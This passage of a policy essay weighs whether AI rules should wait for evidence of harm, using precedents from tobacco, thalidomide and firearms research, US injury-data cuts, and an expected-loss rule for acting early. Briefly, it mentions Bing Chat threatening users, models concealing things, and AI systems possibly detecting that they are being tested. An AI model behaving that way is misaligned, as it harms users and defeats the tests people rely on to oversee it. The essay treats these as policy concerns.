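| Delayed harm | Rarely | Yes, if they run for years | No | No | Warns | Warns | Partly |
| Victims unaware of AI | No | Partly | Yes | No | Warns | Warns | Partly |
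| Deliberate misuse | Partly | Partly | Warns | Warns | Warns | Warns | No |
| Concealment by a company | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Concealment by a model | No | No | Partly | Partly | Warns | Warns | No |

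## Whether rules should wait for data

A regulator who waits for incident data will never act on the harms that the data misses, but one who acts on a guess may take away something useful or make companies pay for a safeguard that doesn't work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma" and deliberately recommends no policy. Others do recommend policies, and much of their disagreement is about which kinds of rule need evidence first.

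### Evidence before restrictions

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers wrote in a statement on Stanford RegLab's website that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting any "highly committal policy". They argued that a major law that misunderstands the risk could do more harm than good. They had in mind the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that year. He and several members of Congress objected that the bill addressed dangers nobody had observed.

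Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of older computer systems. It is sensible to ask about marginal risk, because restricting a chatbot will achieve little if a search engine already gives a criminal the same instructions. Premature programmes can also last a long time, as the driver-centred Action Program of 1946 did.

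Bommasani and 19 colleagues published a revised case for evidence-based AI policy in *Science* in July 2025. Stanford HAI, in *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), describes the paper as a call to put scientific understanding first, but the researchers also urge policymakers not to remain idle while evidence is missing. They recommend that policymakers require large companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers. Some of these measures impose duties on companies, so the remaining argument for waiting applies mainly to restrictions on what companies may build or release.

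Anyone who wants regulators to wait for data must also say when the wait would end. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no established process for AI scientists to reach consensus on policy and proposed that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, create one. The proposal is modeled on the UN's climate panel, which has produced six assessment reports in 37 years. At that pace, an AI panel's reports would describe models that people had stopped using years earlier.

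### Rules that produce evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence may justify postponing substantive rules, but think it makes process rules more urgent.

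They list 15 measures of the second kind, including registration of large models, risk assessments, whistleblower protections and incident reports. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one of these, a government AI institute, as of February 2025. State reporting laws now in force or about to take effect have since added to that.

The best argument for regulating before the data exist is that some evidence will never exist unless a law requires it, because companies that fear lawsuits avoid recording the dangers of their products. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes, and waiting longer would not have produced one.

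Casper and colleagues are less convincing about the drawbacks of process rules. They call the downside of making developers register large models "practically negligible", which is fair for registration but not for an independent risk assessment of every new model. Process rules also do nothing about a harm while the evidence is being collected, and someone has to act on the reports, which NHTSA failed to do with Firestone's tyres. Researchers broadly want the data, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for better reporting by frontier developers. But Bengio and colleagues warn that the existing reporting schemes are too new for anyone to know how useful they will be.

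### Acting before anyone is hurt

The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not expect, and that governments must therefore be able to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop. If that is right, data from today's models would reveal little about the models that matter most. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) attributes the danger to how AI's capabilities interact with institutions and infrastructure, which a count of failures per product would miss.

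Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine clean flights could not rule out a 28 per cent chance of disaster on each launch, because even at that risk, nine clean flights in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). But the engineers already had safety warnings, which were better evidence than the flight record. The example therefore supports acting on hazards and near misses, but it doesn't support acting without any evidence.

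The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply to Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think an intervention needs more justification if it comes before demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also doubt that restrictions on AI would hold. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software but eventually gave up, and online banking now depends on encryption.

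Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on resilience, such as fixing software flaws in hospitals and screening orders for synthetic DNA. But compulsory DNA screening would also be a precaution, because it would burden companies that have hurt nobody in order to prevent an attack that has not happened. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept, when they discuss tests before release, that a few months' delay is worth having if defenders use it. They therefore disagree with Thompson more about which measures work and how much of a burden they impose than about whether to act before harm occurs.

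### Tobacco

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 hospital patients who did not. Two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others, so the odds of smoking were 14 times as high among the cancer patients. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned broadcast advertising from 1971. It gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes only in 2009.

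Tobacco companies spent much of that time paying for research and publicising doubt. In 1965, fifteen years after Doll and Hill's study, a cancer doctor told Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

Casper and colleagues compare the doctor's words with recent statements against AI regulation, and the two are hard to tell apart. The similarity is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't make the recent statements wrong, since people also ask for evidence in good faith. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 statement had undisclosed ties to companies. The 2025 version lists such ties.

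Strong evidence can go unused for years, as the Cornell crash findings did for a decade and the evidence on tobacco did for decades. But tobacco was easier to study than AI. Doll and Hill didn't need the companies' help, because patients could describe their own smoking, and cigarettes changed little over the years a study took. AI developers hold the best records of how people use their products, and they replace those products within months. On the other hand, a mistaken rule on AI could hold back useful medical tools, whereas one on cigarettes would have done the public little harm.

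### Thalidomide

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. About 10,000 babies had severe malformations, often missing or shortened limbs, before the company withdrew the drug in late 1961. The United States avoided most of this harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept refusing to approve the drug. She did not know that it harmed unborn children, but she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. A 1938 law, which Congress passed after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, required companies to submit such evidence before selling a drug.

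In 1962 Congress also required proof that new drugs work and made companies report side effects. Britain, which had no equivalent of the American approval system, set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 for doctors to report suspected reactions. Ten countries began to pool such reports in 1968. As with cars, the law came before systematic surveillance. The case also supports treating missing evidence as a reason to act, provided that a law has already put the burden of proof on the seller.

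Doctors noticed the malformations because they were otherwise extremely rare. If a drug causes 50 cases of a condition that a country normally sees 5 times a year, somebody will soon ask why, but probably nobody will notice 50 extra miscarriages in a country that has 50,000. Many AI harms, including self-harm and fraud, are also common without AI, so extra cases are easy to miss.

Approval before sale has drawbacks too. Sam Peltzman, the economist who later questioned the auto standards, estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs, though others have attributed part of the drop to different causes. Delaying a drug that saves lives can kill people, even if delaying one more sedative hurt few. Approval would also be harder to design for AI because an AI system, unlike a tablet, can vary from one use to the next and may detect that it is being tested.

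### Firearms

In 1993 a federally funded study linked guns in the home to a higher risk of homicide there. Three years later Congress barred the injury centre at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also cut $2.6 million from the centre's budget, the amount it had spent on firearm research the year before.

The wording did not forbid research, but officials had to guess what might count as promotion, and they had just seen what could happen if they guessed wrong. Federal money for firearm research nearly disappeared until Congress set aside $25 million for 2020. Hemenway (2018), in *Building the injury field in North America*, asked 36 pioneers of injury research about the field's disappointments, and half of them mentioned the lack of firearm funding. One asked where HIV research would be after 20 years without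 funding.

States kept recording gun deaths on death certificates, so the country still had a count, but it lost much of the research on how to prevent those deaths. People who oppose a rule can therefore block the studies and then cite the lack of studies as a reason to wait.

AI research depends less on Congress, because companies and private donors pay for much of it. Its weak point is access to data, which governments can reduce as easily as they can cut a budget. Santoro reports that a pending federal proposal would drop the requirement for "model cards", which describe AI tools in health software to the people who use them.

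### What the United States stopped counting

The CDC's injury centre lost about 200 staff in April 2025, according to Axios' *Accidental death data threatened by Trump CDC cuts* (2025). Entire teams disappeared, including those for car crashes, drowning, brain injuries and falls among the elderly, according to NPR (2025). Stone (2025), in *The CDC staff in charge of injury prevention*, reports that staff had been about to launch a system to track concussions. By October, only about 250 of the centre's 700 employees remained, according to Moura (2025), in *CDC layoffs cripple national injury and overdose tracking*.

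The cuts also ended the programme that recorded injuries of every kind through the national hospital network, NEISS. A source told the Reuters reporter Douglas that this would reduce the network's data by 20 to 65 per cent. NEISS still counts injuries from consumer products such as lawnmowers. But most of its data on self-harm and traffic injuries came from the lost programme, and an agency would need that data to link such injuries to chatbots and driverless cars.

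The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which runs NEISS, plans to replace it by early 2027. The old system relied on people reading records by hand at about 70 hospitals and left out 14 states (CPSC, 2026). The replacement would take electronic records from at least 100 hospitals and cover most kinds of injury, so it might restore some of the coverage lost when the all-injury programme ended. But that programme ended well before the new system was due to start. Because the two don't overlap, analysts will struggle to tell a real change in those injuries from a change in method.

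The plan has also alarmed hospitals. Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir (2026), in *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records*, found that the agency wanted hospitals to send the names, addresses and diagnoses of all emergency patients to a private contractor, which told them that taking part was mandatory. Lawyers questioned whether the agency had that power. Robles (2026), in *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records*, reports that by late August the agency was assuring hospitals that participation was voluntary. If the hospitals with the most cautious lawyers now stay out, the sample may no longer represent the country.

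### Keeping a measurement system alive

The CDC's injury centre received about 2 per cent of the agency's budget and depended on Congress for funding every year. The IIHS crash laboratory has been less exposed to politics because insurers pay for it. Insurers might also pay to measure AI harms, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But Santoro notes that AIG and two other carriers have asked regulators to let them limit their exposure to AI claims, and an insurer that stops covering AI has little reason to measure its harms.

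A levy on developers is another option. A charge of 0.02 per cent on combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $20 million a year. The legislature should fix the rate for several years, so that a hostile government or an offended company cannot quickly punish the agency for its findings.

An agency is also harder to silence if the law sets its publication dates and requires it to share copies of its data with universities or other governments. It needs an explicit legal right to the records it collects, and should request only what is necessary. For example, a hospital could report a patient's age, injury and any AI system involved without giving the patient's name.

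People who supply evidence also need protection. Researchers who test a chatbot's safeguards often have to break the company's terms of use, and can lose their accounts or face legal action. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour for this work. The protection should cover people who follow published rules and tell the company what they find, even if the company dislikes the findings.

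### A rule for deciding when to act

Suppose *p* is the chance that a harm happens while a regulator waits for data, *L* is the size of the loss, and *e* is the share of that loss a rule would prevent. The expected loss from waiting that the rule would have prevented is then *p* × *L* × *e*. The regulator should act now if this is greater than *C*, the rule's total cost over the same period, including lost benefits.

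Severity raises *L*. Reversibility matters for both the harm and the rule, because compensation can reduce the loss and an expiry date can limit the damage from a mistaken rule. Speed of change determines whether waiting will produce an answer in time, since a three-year study of a model that is replaced after six months comes too late. Rules can also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which weakens rules based on the computing power used in training.

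| | Help with a biological weapon | Biased hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Possibly millions of deaths | Lost work and income for many people |
| Reversibility | None | Partial, through compensation or a new decision |
| Speed of change | New models arrive before a long study could finish | Auditors can retest each new version within weeks |
| Cost of waiting | One event could cause the whole loss | The loss builds up steadily |
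| Do now | Tests before release, safeguards, DNA screening | Records, notice to applicants, independent audits |
| Wait for more evidence | A ban on freely available models | A ban on the software |

Suppose an attack with the biological weapon would kill 10 million people, and safeguards costing $1 billion a year would prevent half of such attacks. If each life is worth $10 million, a little less than US regulators assume, the safeguards are worth their cost when the yearly chance of an attack is above 1 in 50,000. If a ban on freely available models were equally effective but cost $100 billion a year, the chance would have to be above 1 in 500. Experts might well agree that the risk exceeds the lower threshold but disagree about whether it exceeds the higher one.

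This calculation can justify almost anything if someone assumes a large enough disaster, so the regulator should also require evidence that the danger is plausible. There is some such evidence for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make these weapons.

Suppose the hiring software wrongly rejects 10,000 people a year, and the human recruiters who would replace it would wrongly reject between 5,000 and 20,000. A ban might prevent up to 5,000 wrongful rejections a year or add up to 10,000. If auditors can find out in six months whether a ban would reduce the total, a ban would have prevented at most 2,500 wrongful rejections during that time.

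The regulator should announce before the audit how it will respond to the results. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "if-then" rules of this kind, because people who disagree about what the evidence will show can still agree on how to respond to it. For example, a vendor might have to withdraw its software if equally qualified applicants from one group get a fifth fewer interviews than those from another. The same penalty should apply if the vendor fails to hand over its records on time, so that it gains nothing by withholding them.
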